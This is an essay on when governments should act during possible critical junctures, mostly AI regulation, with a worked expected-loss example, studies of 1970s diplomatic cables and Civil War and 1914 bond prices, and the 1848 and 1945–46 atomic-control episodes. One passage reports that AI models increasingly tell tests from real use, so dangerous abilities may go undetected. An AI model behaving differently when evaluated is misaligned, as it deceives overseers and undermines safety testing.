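Bengio and colleagues give an example of how quickly a rule can become outdated. Some laws require extra precautions for AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers a question, so a model below the threshold may be more capable than lawmakers expected. A government that waited for the technology to settle would have avoided this mistake, but it might have waited a very long time, because the best systems improve from month to month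 and major laws usually take years.

A government can collect evidence while it waits. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, treats this as a complement to measures short of regulation, such as encouraging insurance so that companies pay for more of the harm they cause. China, the European Union and the United States have begun to require or promote safety testing, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. These measures make waiting more useful, because a government without them may know little more after a year.

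### What waiting costs

An invented example shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose a government is considering a new AI regulator. If it creates one and no critical juncture was under way, the needless reform costs 1. If there was a juncture and the government missed it, the loss is 9. A timely reform costs nothing extra. Write *p* for the probability that the juncture is real:

expected loss from acting now = (1 − p) × 1

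expected loss from never acting = p × 9

If those are the only choices, the government should act when *p* is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. Fermi's estimate would exactly equal that threshold. Rabi's reply makes sense if missing a bomb would be much more than nine times as bad as taking needless precautions.

Suppose the government can also wait a year, after which it will know for certain whether the juncture is real. If the probability of a real juncture is 20 per cent, acting now has an expected loss of 0.8. Waiting causes a loss only if the juncture is real and the window for institutional choice closes during the year, so its expected loss is 0.2 × 9, or 1.8, times the chance that the window closes. Waiting is better if that chance is below about 44 per cent. If the probability of a real juncture is 50 per cent, waiting is better only if the chance of the window closing is below about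 11 per cent. So an official can believe that acting now is better than never acting and still be right to wait.

The result depends heavily on what the year teaches. Suppose a study gives the right answer only 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the juncture is real. Even if the window stays open, following the study has an expected loss of 0.52, made up of 0.36 for real junctures that it misses and 0.16 for needless reforms that it recommends. Waiting now wins only if the chance of closing is below about 22 per cent. The table shows this and some other changes, all at a probability of 20 per cent:

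| Change to the example | Loss from acting now | Waiting wins if the chance of closing is below |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.8 | 44% |
| Evidence is right 80% of the time | 0.8 | 22% |
| Evidence is right 70% of the time | 0.8 | 2% |
| A needless reform costs only 0.25, because it is easy to undo | 0.2 | 11% |
| A needless reform costs 3, because it is hard to undo | 2.4 | Any chance |

If the evidence is right less than about 69 per cent of the time, even a reassuring study leaves the probability above 10 per cent. The government would then act whatever the study found, so it may as well act now.

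Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Grace is about this accuracy. Yudkowsky expects another year of AI progress to leave people about as uncertain as before, which would make waiting nearly useless. Grace expects the evidence and the discussion to keep improving. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues write that AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. This supports Yudkowsky's view, because more testing may not produce better evidence.

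Nobody can measure how much more harmful it is to miss a juncture than to act when there isn't one. Someone who believes it is 999 times as harmful should act even if the probability of a juncture is only 0.1 per cent, and almost any proposed reform would pass that test. People can use the arithmetic to find out whether they disagree about the stakes, the odds or the time left, but not to settle the disagreement.

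### Reversible and conditional measures

Lawmakers can reduce the harm of a needless reform by making it easy to undo. A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. In the example, if the harm of a needless reform falls from 1 to 0.25, acting now is better than waiting when the chance of the window closing is above about 11 per cent.

But a reform that is easy to undo may disappear when people need it. In the example, a one-in-three chance of lapsing during a real juncture would erase its whole advantage over a permanent reform. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and in 2004 it let the ban expire. Because keeping the ban required a new vote, its opponents could end it without winning a vote for repeal.

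Sunset clauses can also fail in the opposite way. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set sixteen of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent, and the other two lapsed in 2020. By the first deadline, agencies had built their work around the new powers and could argue that losing them would be dangerous. Under a sunset clause, legislators must decide again, but by then the law may have changed who influences the decision.

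A review date is weaker, because the law stays in force unless somebody changes it. The United Nations Charter put a proposal for a review conference on the General Assembly's agenda for 1955. The Assembly agreed to hold one at an appropriate time but never has. Reviews probably work better when an official has the power to act on the results. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, sets a threshold for training computation and lets the European Commission change it without a new law.

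A third approach, often called an if-then commitment, is to agree in advance on which findings will trigger which actions. For example, a developer could commit to tightening security and restricting access if tests show that its model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. Governments can similarly draft treaty texts in advance for use in a crisis.

Grace gives a good reason for making such plans early, when nobody has to look frightened in front of others. A dean can sit in a quiet office and write a rule requiring students to leave a dormitory when the alarm rings. Since people build fire alarms, Grace suggests building one for AI by choosing measurable warning signs in advance and getting respected authorities to agree on the response. If that worked, it would partly answer Yudkowsky's argument that no event will make the danger obvious to everyone, because only the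 people who agreed to the response would have to keep their word.

According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve AI companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many of the actions in them are if-then commitments. That year several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models had crossed a danger threshold. This position says people should act the same way, without waiting for proof. However, most of the commitments are voluntary, and companies can change the triggers they set for themselves. The frameworks also differ in where they put the thresholds and what happens once a threshold is crossed, and there is little evidence yet on how well they work.

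### The risk of locking in a mistake

Critics of early action can point out that if choices made during a critical juncture are unusually hard to reverse, bad choices made then are too. A licensing rule written in a hurry may suit the largest companies, which can afford the lawyers, and those companies will then defend it. Officials build careers around administering it, and smaller firms that might have campaigned against it never get started.

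In the example, if the loss from a needless reform is 3 instead of 1 and the probability of a real juncture is 20 per cent, acting now has an expected loss of 2.4, which is worse than the 1.8 from never acting. The example also assumes that a timely reform always works. If the loss from a needless reform is 1 again, but half of hurried reforms fail when the juncture is real, acting now has an expected loss of 1.7, barely better than never acting.

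People who favour acting early can reply that waiting also locks things in. While a government waits, companies build data centres, customers come to depend on their products, and both gain reasons to resist later rules. The drivers on Brian Arthur's island got locked in without any law. This reply seems right, but it doesn't show that a hurried law would be better than what develops without one, so a government still has to compare the two.

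A better reply is to begin with measures that would do little harm if they proved needless. A duty to report serious accidents requires some paperwork from companies, and it produces evidence that helps a government decide whether to go further. A ban or a licensing system is much riskier to introduce on a guess. Those drafting the AI bills now before the US Congress have to choose among such measures.

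Reporting rules will not be enough if the juncture is about something larger, such as a treaty limiting what states may build. Such a treaty has to be hard to leave, because countries will not give up much if their rivals can withdraw next year. The governments that negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s faced this problem, because some, including Italy's, did not want to renounce nuclear weapons forever. They agreed on an initial term of twenty-five years, after which the members would decide whether to continue. In 1995 they extended the treaty indefinitely.

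## How well contemporaries judge what will matter

In the AI regulator example, waiting made sense only if a year's evidence would be fairly accurate, but the accuracy figures were assumptions. Researchers can check how accurately people have judged their own times if those people recorded their judgments before anyone knew the outcome. Diplomatic cables and market prices both meet that condition. In both, contemporaries picked up some of what later mattered, along with a great deal that did not.

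### Two million diplomatic cables

Danto argued that nobody can know an event's historical significance when it happens. *Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) tested how far this holds in practice, using 1,952,029 cables that US diplomats and the State Department exchanged between 1973 and 1979. Some reported secret talks with foreign leaders, but most dealt with routine matters such as travel schedules and embassy parties.

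They estimated how important each cable had seemed at the time by scoring the way its author had marked it. Two historians who knew the period read hundreds of cables closely. Their reading produced a list of 22 markings that suggested importance or the lack of it, each with a positive or negative weight. A secret classification raised the score, as did the label "Cherokee", which meant that the president or the secretary of state should see the cable. A label for administrative business lowered the score.

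For the later judgment they used *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official documentary history of American foreign policy, which State Department historians compile decades after the events. The historians included 1,723 of the cables, about one in 1,133.

The diplomats' markings gave some indication of what would matter. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned major events of the period, such as the Iranian Revolution, the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty and Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia. But across the full set, the highest-scoring cables were only about four percentage points more likely than the lowest-scoring ones to end up in the official history.

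### Precision, recall and base rates

To turn the score into a prediction, Risi and colleagues chose a threshold and flagged every cable above it as one that historians would publish. Two numbers show how well this works:

precision = published cables among those flagged / all flagged cables

recall = published cables among those flagged / all published cables

Low precision means many false alarms, and low recall means many misses. A stricter threshold usually improves precision and worsens recall. The F1 score combines them in one number between 0 and 1, which is low if either of them is low:

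F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Overall accuracy would be a useless measure here, because a clerk who predicted that historians would publish none of the documents would be right about more than 99.9 per cent of them.

Risi and colleagues began with an easy task, in which there was one unpublished cable for every published one, and then added more and more unpublished cables:

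| Unpublished cables for each published one | Best F1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.24 |
| 1,132 (the full set) | 0.05 |

The diplomats were as good at marking cables in the last row as in the first, but the last row had far more unimportant cables to mistake for important ones. Suppose a rule flags 86 per cent of published cables and 14 per cent of unpublished ones. If there are equal numbers of each, 86 per cent of its flags are right, but if there are 1,132 unpublished cables for every published one, only about one flag in 185 is right. Statisticians call the share of cases that really are important the base rate. When it is this low, even a good rule produces mostly false alarms. A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms but misses most of the published cables.

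In another test, Risi and colleagues used only the 321,654 cables from 1979, of which historians had published 168. They compared the importance score with a machine-learning model trained on the 1973–78 cables. The model could use each cable's text and all its labels, and it learned from the historians' choices which features were associated with publication.

| 1979 cables | Importance score | Machine-learning model |
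|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 770 | 200 |
| Published cables found | 17 | 27 |
| False alarms | 753 | 173 |
| Misses | 151 | 141 |
| Precision | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Recall | 10% | 16% |

About 98 per cent of the cables the score flagged were not in the official history, but a flagged cable was still about 42 times more likely to be there than one picked at random. For the model, the figure is about 260. Either list would be useful to an archivist with a week to check it, but a government that had to call a meeting after every flag would soon stop reading the flagged cables. Both methods would probably do slightly worse in real use, because Risi and colleagues already knew which cables were in the history when they picked the thresholds that gave the best F1.

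Although Risi and colleagues named the model after Danto's Ideal Chronicler, they also trained it on choices that historians made decades later. This gave it some hindsight about what interests historians, which no diplomat had in 1979. It still missed 141 of the 168 published cables. But it had no information about the world beyond the cables, and its methods are now old, so we shouldn't treat its results as the best that a well-informed person could do.

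The score and the model also made different mistakes. Only three published cables were on both lists. The false alarms with the highest scores were mostly secret cables, often urgent ones, such as reports of delicate contacts with foreign leaders. The model relied more on subject matter. It ranked a cable headed "Passing the Torch: Saddam Is Solidly In Charge" in the top 0.03 per cent, although its author had not marked it urgent.

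### What a cable can stand for

Risi and colleagues treat each cable as a stand-in for an event, which probably makes contemporaries look worse than they were. Egypt's negotiations with Israel, for example, took up many cables, and the historians had no reason to print them all. Risi and colleagues read the 200 cables that the model had flagged and found that 83 of the 173 false alarms were about the same subjects as the correct flags. Counting those as correct raises precision from 13.5 to 55 per cent and, by their calculation, F1 from 0.14 to 0.24. Finding the right subject matters most to somebody trying to recognize a critical juncture, so I would give the higher figures at least as much weight as the lower ones.

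Publication is an imperfect sign of significance too. The official history covers foreign policy, so a cable that mattered mainly to another country's courts or trade unions was unlikely to be included. The history was also unfinished when the study appeared. Its first volume on the Tehran hostage crisis, which began in November 1979, came out only in 2020, so some of the false alarms from 1979 may now count as hits.

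The misses are harder to explain away. The published cable that the model ranked second lowest was part of a review of the State Department's policy against hiring gay people. It looked like paperwork, as did the legal changes that Tarrow described, and its author had filed it as administrative and left it unclassified. Historians now see it as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights, but nothing else in the volumes for those years resembles it, so the model had no similar examples to learn from.

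Contemporaries are much better at noticing large shocks. In *Mining Events with Declassified Diplomatic Documents*, Gao, Goetz and colleagues (2020) studied how the volume of cables about each country or subject rose and fell between 1973 and 1977, without using the text of the cables. The main bursts of traffic corresponded well with events in standard reference works. Traffic jumped with the Cyprus coup in July 1974 and the fall of Saigon in April 1975, while cables about Finland showed no burst. But traffic also jumped every year when the United Nations General Assembly met. A burst shows that diplomats were busy, which is some evidence of a shock but very little evidence that the outcome was open.

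The base rate is also much higher for critical junctures than for cables, at least when the question is about a single important institution. If one country in twenty is at a juncture in a given year, as in the earlier survey example, about 24 per cent of the same rule's alarms would be correct, instead of about half of one per cent. Nobody has shown that people can judge junctures this well. Still, the 98 per cent false-alarm rate comes from sorting everything that crossed a diplomat's desk, and there is no reason to expect the same rate for a narrower question.

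### Warning signs before two upheavals

People may miss something important because they ignored the signs or because there were few signs to see. Inquiries into intelligence failures usually assume that the signs were there and that somebody should have understood what they meant together. The political scientist James Wirtz calls this the First Law of Intelligence Failure.

*Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures* (Kern, Gustafson and Hansen, 2026) checked the law against State Department cables about Iran and Afghanistan from 1973 onwards. The Iran cables run up to the revolution's victory in February 1979, and the Afghanistan cables up to the Soviet invasion that December. The revolution badly surprised Washington. In May 1977 the State Department had judged the shah stronger at home than at any time in his rule. Afghanistan is a more disputed case, because American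 officials had watched Soviet involvement grow but many did not expect a full-scale invasion.

Kern and colleagues used a language model to turn each cable into a list of numbers, so that cables with similar meanings got similar numbers. They then looked for cables whose content differed sharply from that of others sent within the same 90 days, and for abrupt month-to-month changes in the cables' overall subject matter.

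Unusual cables were no more common before the upheavals than in quiet years, and were slightly more common in the first half of the period. One from 1978 passed on a report that Khomeini was getting arms from Libya, which now looks like a warning. But others from 1973 and 1976 described student unrest in Iran that came to nothing. Cables from 1974 and 1975 described President Daoud's government in Afghanistan as unstable, but it survived until 1978. Analysts who raised no alarm over these earlier cables were right at the time. Many of the unusual Afghan cables from 1979 were optimistic about Soviet restraint.

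Changes in the overall subject matter became more frequent as the crises approached. In the Iranian cables, they became noticeable in late 1977, more than a year before the shah left the country. Kern and colleagues point out that these changes were not exceptionally large compared with earlier ones, so an analyst would have had trouble knowing that they mattered.

The method cannot settle whether good warnings existed, because an unusual cable need not be important. One of the strongest outliers concerned trade in dried apricots. Once unrest fills the reporting, further reports of it are no longer unusual, so the count of outliers may fall just as real warnings multiply. Kern and colleagues also had only diplomatic reporting, whereas analysts at the time could draw on secret intelligence. But their comparison with quiet years, which many inquiries leave out, weakens the First Law considerably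 because it shows that signs of trouble had been appearing for years before both upheavals.

At least one official recognized the danger in Iran before the shah fell. On 9 November 1978 the American ambassador, William Sullivan, sent a telegram titled "Thinking the Unthinkable", which discussed the shah's possible fall and Khomeini's possible role afterwards. The shah left about ten weeks later. By then, Kern and colleagues report, decision-makers in Washington lacked either the attention or the ability to act on the telegram.

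### The greenback in the American Civil War

Prices may show what people believed more reliably than diplomatic cables do, because a trader who misjudges the news loses money, while a diplomat risks very little by marking a dull cable as urgent. In 1862 the United States began issuing greenbacks, paper dollars that the Treasury would not exchange for gold. People expected the government to redeem them after the Civil War, but a longer and costlier war made full redemption less likely. Traders in New York bought and sold greenbacks for gold every day, so the price reflected how they thought the war was going.

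Willard, Guinnane and Rosen (1996), in *Turning Points in the Civil War*, used these prices to find out which events contemporaries saw as turning points. Instead of starting from historians' lists, they searched for shifts in price that lasted at least 50 trading days, and only then looked for news that might explain them. They found seven:

| Date | Immediate shift in price | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
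| 23 September 1862 | −0.44% | Battle of Antietam; Emancipation Proclamation |
| 8 January 1863 | −1.40% | Proposal to issue $300 million more greenbacks |
| 6 July 1863 | +1.56% | Union victories at Gettysburg and Vicksburg |
| 27 August 1863 | −0.63% | Unknown |
| 12 July 1864 | +4.80% | End of a Confederate raid on Washington |
| 24 August 1864 | +0.40% | Rumours of a peace conference |
| 8 March 1865 | +2.60% | Unknown |

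The full effects were larger, because each day's price also depended on earlier prices. The greenback rose by about 13 per cent in the few days around the news from Gettysburg and Vicksburg.

Historians agree with the traders about Gettysburg, but they usually pay little attention to the raid of July 1864. General Jubal Early's Confederates came within five miles of the White House while most of Washington's defenders were away besieging Petersburg. Early's retreat produced the largest market shift of the war.

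Several events that historians stress hardly show up in greenback prices. The greenback did not move after the Second Battle of Bull Run or when Lincoln removed General McClellan from command. It rose by about 3 per cent after the Union victory at Chattanooga, then lost nearly all of the gain within days. When Lincoln won re-election in November 1864, the greenback dipped and recovered two days later. Traders may still have thought the election important. Prices respond to surprises, so a formative event that everybody expects may not move them.

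The greenback's price also reflected the war's expected cost, which is different from its historical effects. The Emancipation Proclamation made ending slavery in the Confederacy a Union war aim and was arguably the most important institutional decision of the war. Traders seem to have taken it mainly as a sign that the war would be longer, and the price fell slightly. In August 1864 the price rose on rumours that Lincoln might drop abolition as a condition for peace talks. Judged by immediate price shifts alone, Early's retreat would rank as about eleven times as important as the Proclamation and Antietam together. Willard and colleagues warn against using the price changes to measure historical importance.

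Markets in Confederate assets had different turning points from the greenback, so a single market cannot show what contemporaries in general thought. *Turning points in the US Civil War* (2000) examines Confederate bonds that traded in London from March 1863 and finds only two lasting shifts. One followed Gettysburg and Vicksburg, and the other followed the fall of Atlanta in September 1864, which is not among the greenback's turning points. Weidenmier (2002), in *Turning Points in the U.S. Civil War*, finds that the Confederacy's own paper money also had different turning points from the greenback.

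The causes in the table are partly guesswork, since anyone who knows the date of a price change can usually find some news to go with it. To their credit, Willard and colleagues left two of the seven changes unexplained. They could tell lasting shifts from passing ones only because they knew the next 50 days of prices. A trader who saw the greenback jump after Chattanooga could not know that the gain would vanish.

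### Bond markets before August 1914

In *Political risk and the international bond market* (2006), the historian Niall Ferguson uses bond prices to study the approach of the First World War. He finds that political events affected the London market much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880, and concludes that to investors the war "truly came as a bolt from the blue".

*Earning from History?* (Ferguson 2008) gives weekly yields for consols, the British government's benchmark bonds, in the summer of 1914. A bond's yield rises when its price falls, so growing fear of war should have pushed yields up. Consols yielded 3.33 per cent on 26 June, two days before the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, and 3.29 per cent on 17 July, so investors were paying slightly more for them than before the assassination. By 31 July the yield was 3.55 per cent, which means the price had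 fallen by about 7 per cent in two weeks. The London Stock Exchange closed that day and did not reopen until January.

Austrian bonds reacted earlier. Their yield rose from 4.65 to 4.94 per cent in the week to 17 July, before Austria sent Serbia its ultimatum. Some investors had evidently noticed that Austria was in trouble, but they did not expect the trouble to reach London.

Investors had been warned about what a great war would do. Ferguson (2005), in *Political Risk and the International Bond Market*, quotes an 1885 article in *The Economist* that described the likely financial effects in detail, including heavy government borrowing, a rush for gold and possibly bankruptcy and revolution in Russia. Investors could have known of the danger for decades without expecting it to come in August 1914.

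Ferguson argues that the war cannot have been highly probable beforehand, or more of these well-informed people would have seen it coming. But an event can be likely without well-informed people realizing it. In Kuran's example of the ten protesters, nobody could see how close the population was to revolt. Nor does the fact that war broke out show that investors misjudged the risk. Suppose a bond is worth 100 if peace lasts and 60 if war comes, and the true chance of war is 10 per cent. The right price is 96. Nine times out of ten, peace lasts, the price rises to 100 and the episode gets no attention. The other time, the price falls by more than a third, and investors seem to have missed a risk that they had priced correctly.

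Chadefaux (2017), in *Market anticipations of conflict onsets*, examined government bond yields around wars between and within states from 1816 to 2007. He found that investors tended to underestimate the risk before a war and react with surprise once it began, and that their record has not improved in two centuries. Kapstein, Rexer and Rivera-Triviño (2023), in *Pricing Conflict Risk*, object that price swings after violence do not by themselves show that the market had mispriced the risk. To show that, researchers also need to examine crises that passed without a war. Chadefaux adds that a war may become less likely once people predict it. If governments prevent some of the wars they see coming, the wars that do happen will tend to be the unexpected ones, and forecasters will look less accurate than they are.

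Other evidence suggests that investors do respond to the threat of war. Verdickt (2020), in *The Effect of War Risk on Managerial and Investor Behavior*, found that investors on the Brussels stock exchange before 1914 reacted badly when newspapers carried more news of war, and that companies cut dividends and postponed share offerings. Investors in Belgium, a small country between France and Germany, may have had more reason to pay attention than those in London. Federle, Greenwood and colleagues (2026), in *Wars, threats, and the sovereign bond market*, studied more than 90 countries since 1822 and found that military threats lower the bond prices of the threatened states but not those of the states making the threats.

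London investors were much quicker to anticipate war in the 1930s than in 1914. German bonds fell in London almost as soon as Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and French bonds began to slide in 1935. Fear of war was not the only cause, since the Depression and defaults had also disrupted bond markets. But by October 1938, *The Economist* wrote that almost everyone in the City had considered war a strong possibility. Ferguson thinks investors had learned from 1914, and suggests more tentatively that such lessons fade after about twenty-five years.

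Montagu Norman, the governor of the Bank of England, called war "as remote as the Millennium" in April 1935, and he still doubted in early 1939 that it was coming. Yet in the autumn of 1936 he had secretly told officials to plan for war, as a normal precaution against an emergency he never expected to happen, so the Bank had a plan even though his forecast was wrong.

### Hindsight and the growth of crisis talk

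Researchers need records like these because people remember their own forecasts badly. In 1972, before President Nixon's visits to Peking and Moscow, Fischhoff and his fellow psychologist Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. After the visits, they asked the students to recall their estimates. The results, published in 1975, showed that students tended to recall higher probabilities than they had given for outcomes they believed had happened. Psychologists call this hindsight bias.

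Hindsight bias makes contemporaries seem better at recognizing formative moments than they were, and it slows their improvement. Someone who gave a war a 10 per cent chance but remembers saying 40 per cent sees a smaller error to learn from. Historians can make a similar error. Ferguson points out that histories of the First World War usually describe a series of escalating crises, which makes the war seem highly probable. But the first hint he could find in the English financial press that the Balkan crisis might affect markets was on page 19 of *The Times* of 22 July 1914.

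Kern and colleagues suggest that analysts could classify signals in advance and keep the results secret until the outcome is known. Researchers could then see whether the signals had helped, without relying on anyone's memory. Kern and colleagues are not sure that such a study is feasible, and for institutions that change over decades, it would also take decades to complete.

The other distortion is that people now announce crises more often. In *The Times*, the share of coverage that uses the word "crisis" or a related term rose from less than 1 per cent in 1800 to roughly 3.5 per cent in 2015. This is a count of words, unlike the index of institutional uncertainty that Callen and colleagues built from the same newspaper. Part of the rise may reflect changes in what the paper covers and how journalists use the word. War's share of crisis coverage has fallen steadily, a decline that even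 the two world wars did not reverse, while the share about economic and financial crises has grown.

A newspaper's talk of crisis is weaker evidence of a formative moment than it used to be, unless such moments have become several times as common since 1800. The phrase "historic moment" is inflated too. Risi and colleagues found more than 100 uses of it a month in a simple web search.

Frequent announcements also make hindsight bias worse. When commentators declare many crises, some declarations will come just before a real turning point by chance, and people will remember those and forget the rest. A columnist who has announced a crisis every year for ten years can quote the last column as proof of foresight if a turning point follows, but readers would need to see the other nine to judge that claim.

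## Four moments of institutional choice and how participants read them

Cables and market prices help show how often contemporaries judged events correctly, but historical cases are better for showing who could have acted on a correct judgment. In the revolutions of 1848, the attempt to control atomic energy in 1945–46, the Messina talks of 1955 and the financial crisis of 2008, participants left fairly clear statements of what they thought was happening. Because these cases are famous, we can't use them to estimate how common each kind of error is.

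### The revolutions of 1848

On 27 January 1848 Alexis de Tocqueville, a writer and politician, warned the French Chamber of Deputies that a revolution was near. Four weeks later King Louis-Philippe abdicated, and by April The Spectator in London was recommending the speech to its readers as a prophecy.

In *The Recollections of Alexis de Tocqueville*, Tocqueville admitted that he had not been as alarmed as he sounded and had not expected a revolution like the one that came. The other deputies had not believed him either. For years ministers had accused the opposition of endangering society, and the opposition had accused ministers of ruining the monarchy, until neither side took such warnings seriously.

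In March crowds won concessions in Vienna, Berlin, Milan and most of the smaller German capitals. Prince Metternich, who had directed Austria's foreign policy since 1809, fled to England. Friedrich Engels had already announced in a Brussels newspaper that the age of democracy was beginning and that the rule of the bourgeoisie would collapse everywhere. German liberals hoped for milder change, and that spring they elected a parliament in Frankfurt to write a constitution for a united Germany.

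They were right that the situation was open. The king of Prussia pulled his troops out of Berlin and rode through the city in the revolutionaries' colours. But he kept his army, and the Frankfurt parliament had none. When it wanted to fight Denmark over Schleswig and Holstein, it had to rely on Prussian soldiers, and in August Prussia signed a truce without the parliament's consent.

The revolutionaries also feared one another. Liberty Fund's *Tocqueville on the 1848 Revolution in Paris (1851)* reproduces his description of Paris in May 1848, with a hundred thousand armed workmen who had no jobs and not enough to eat. In June the new republic's government crushed a workers' rising there. By November the Austrian army had retaken Prague, Milan and Vienna, and the following year it defeated Hungary with Russian help. In April 1849 the king of Prussia refused the German crown that the Frankfurt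 parliament offered him.

The historian G. M. Trevelyan called 1848 the turning point at which modern history failed to turn. Hawgood (1948), in *1848*, considers this a half-truth, since the revolutions gave the world a shock from which it had never recovered. *1848-1948*, a centenary article from New Zealand, is gloomier and finds no practical result except new rights for Austrian peasants. That overlooks a good deal:

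| Institution | Change in 1848–49 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| German national parliament | First election, spring 1848 | Troops dispersed its last members in June 1849 |
| French republic | Proclamation, February 1848 | Louis-Napoleon made himself emperor in 1852 |
| Votes for all Frenchmen | Decree of March 1848 | Parliament cut the electorate in 1850; Louis-Napoleon restored it in 1851, and it lasted |
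| Slavery in French colonies | Abolition, April 1848 | Abolition was permanent |
| Austrian peasants' labour dues | Abolition, September 1848 | Abolition was permanent |
| Constitution of Piedmont | Royal grant, March 1848 | It became Italy's constitution and lasted until 1948 |
| Constitution of Prussia | Royal decree, December 1848 | It lasted, with revisions, until 1918 |

Most of the lasting changes either suited the rulers who returned to power or took little away from them. In July 1848, Hans Kudlich, a 24-year-old farmer's son, proposed freeing the Austrian peasants. The emperor's ministers later dissolved the parliament that had passed his law, but they kept the law. When Kudlich tried to raise the countryside to defend Vienna that October, few peasants came, presumably because they already had what they wanted.

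In 1848, Germany came close to being united by its own parliament. It did not unite until 1871, through three wars and under the Prussian king. Those who announced a new age in 1848 were right that the situation was open but wrong about how long their gains would last, and Engels conceded in 1895 that history had proved him wrong. The historian Lewis Namier was more generous in a centenary lecture, which Age of the Sage's *The European revolutions of 1848-1849* quotes, calling the year "a seed-plot of history" that had determined the following century. His claim is hard to test because almost any later nationalist or socialist movement has some precursor in 1848.

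### International control of atomic energy, 1945–46

Unlike the Frankfurt liberals, who had little time to think, the scientists who built the atomic bomb had several years, and some of them used the time to work out what it would do to world politics. A group of them in Chicago sent *The Franck Report* (1945) to the US secretary of war two months before Hiroshima. It is one of the most accurate documents in this history. It predicted that a nuclear arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb, and that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

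The scientists proposed demonstrating the bomb to other countries in a desert or on a barren island, then offering to give it up if everyone else accepted effective controls. An international board could ration uranium ore or track every pound mined. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), neither the committee in charge of atomic policy nor its scientific advisers, who included Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, seriously considered these ideas about control.

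Many officials expected the American atomic monopoly to last much longer. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the proposals made between 1944 and 1946, reports that one American war plan was based on the assumption that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked both precision industry and good uranium. The Franck Report had already argued that a country covering a fifth of the world's land was very likely to find good uranium. Officials who shared Groves's view had less reason to bargain.

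Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, came to think that time was short. Omnilogy's *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020), a repost of a 1996 article by James Chace, recounts that Stimson had once considered the bomb a "master card" in dealing with Moscow but changed his mind after Hiroshima. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) urged the president on 11 September to discuss control of the bomb with the Russians. Patterson, in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, supported him and suggested that the United States might propose stopping work on bombs after talking to Britain. Another official paper, published by the U.S. State Department, argued that American pre-eminence would wane, so the government should do all it could before other nations had bombs. In the terms used here, these men had recognized a window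 for institutional choice and knew roughly why it would close.

### The plan and its failure

In January 1946 the United Nations created a commission on atomic energy, and the State Department asked five consultants, including Oppenheimer, to work out a plan. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they write that they had expected to list options without recommending any. After seven weeks of almost continuous work they agreed on a plan and felt hopeful about it. They wanted a decision before the arms race, which they considered "already launched", became impossible to stop.

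The consultants did not think inspection would be enough, because if countries could run their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to guess what each plant was for. They therefore wanted an international authority to own all the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. A dangerous plant run by anyone else would then be a clear warning. The authority would also spread its plants among different countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, others could respond with theirs.

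*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says the United States would eventually give up its bombs, stockpiles and factories, but leaves the order of these steps to negotiation because it might affect whether countries accepted the plan, but not whether the plan worked. That made sense as engineering, but in the talks, who would give up what first was one of the main reasons no agreement was possible. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, Wu (1972) faults American negotiators for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union required.

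President Truman gave the negotiation to Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted. In his speech to the commission on 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he told delegates: "Now, if ever, is the time to act for the common good." He wanted swift punishment for violators, with no great power able to veto it. He also wanted an early survey of the world's uranium. The United States would keep making bombs until the system was working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet plan that put disarmament before controls. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and the veto would remain.

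Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking to see both at once. Wallace and others also pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war regardless of the voting rules. Baruch had stressed the veto so much in public that it was hard for him to compromise on it.

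Public attention was fading too. A week after Baruch's speech, The Spectator (1946) observed that the first horror had worn off and that people felt an "urge to forget". At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's proposals and none voted against, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals still needed approval from the Security Council, where Moscow could block them, so the plan was effectively finished. Talks continued, but OSTI's *international control*, an American government history, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947.

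### Was agreement ever possible?

Chace thinks the United States and the Soviet Union might well have reached an agreement if Truman had followed Stimson and Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would probably have been enough to prevent it. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb Soviet plants, and many American officials wanted to keep the bomb because their army in Europe was shrinking. Zaidi and Dafoe think even a much better-run negotiation would probably have failed, and that success would have needed something drastic, such as Stalin dying in the autumn of 1945.

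Part of this disagreement is about dates. According to a Times Higher Education review, Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* argues that news of Soviet atomic spying made it "political suicide" for Truman to trust Moscow. That news broke in February 1946, so the Baruch Plan could have been hopeless that June even if an approach in September 1945 had stood some chance.

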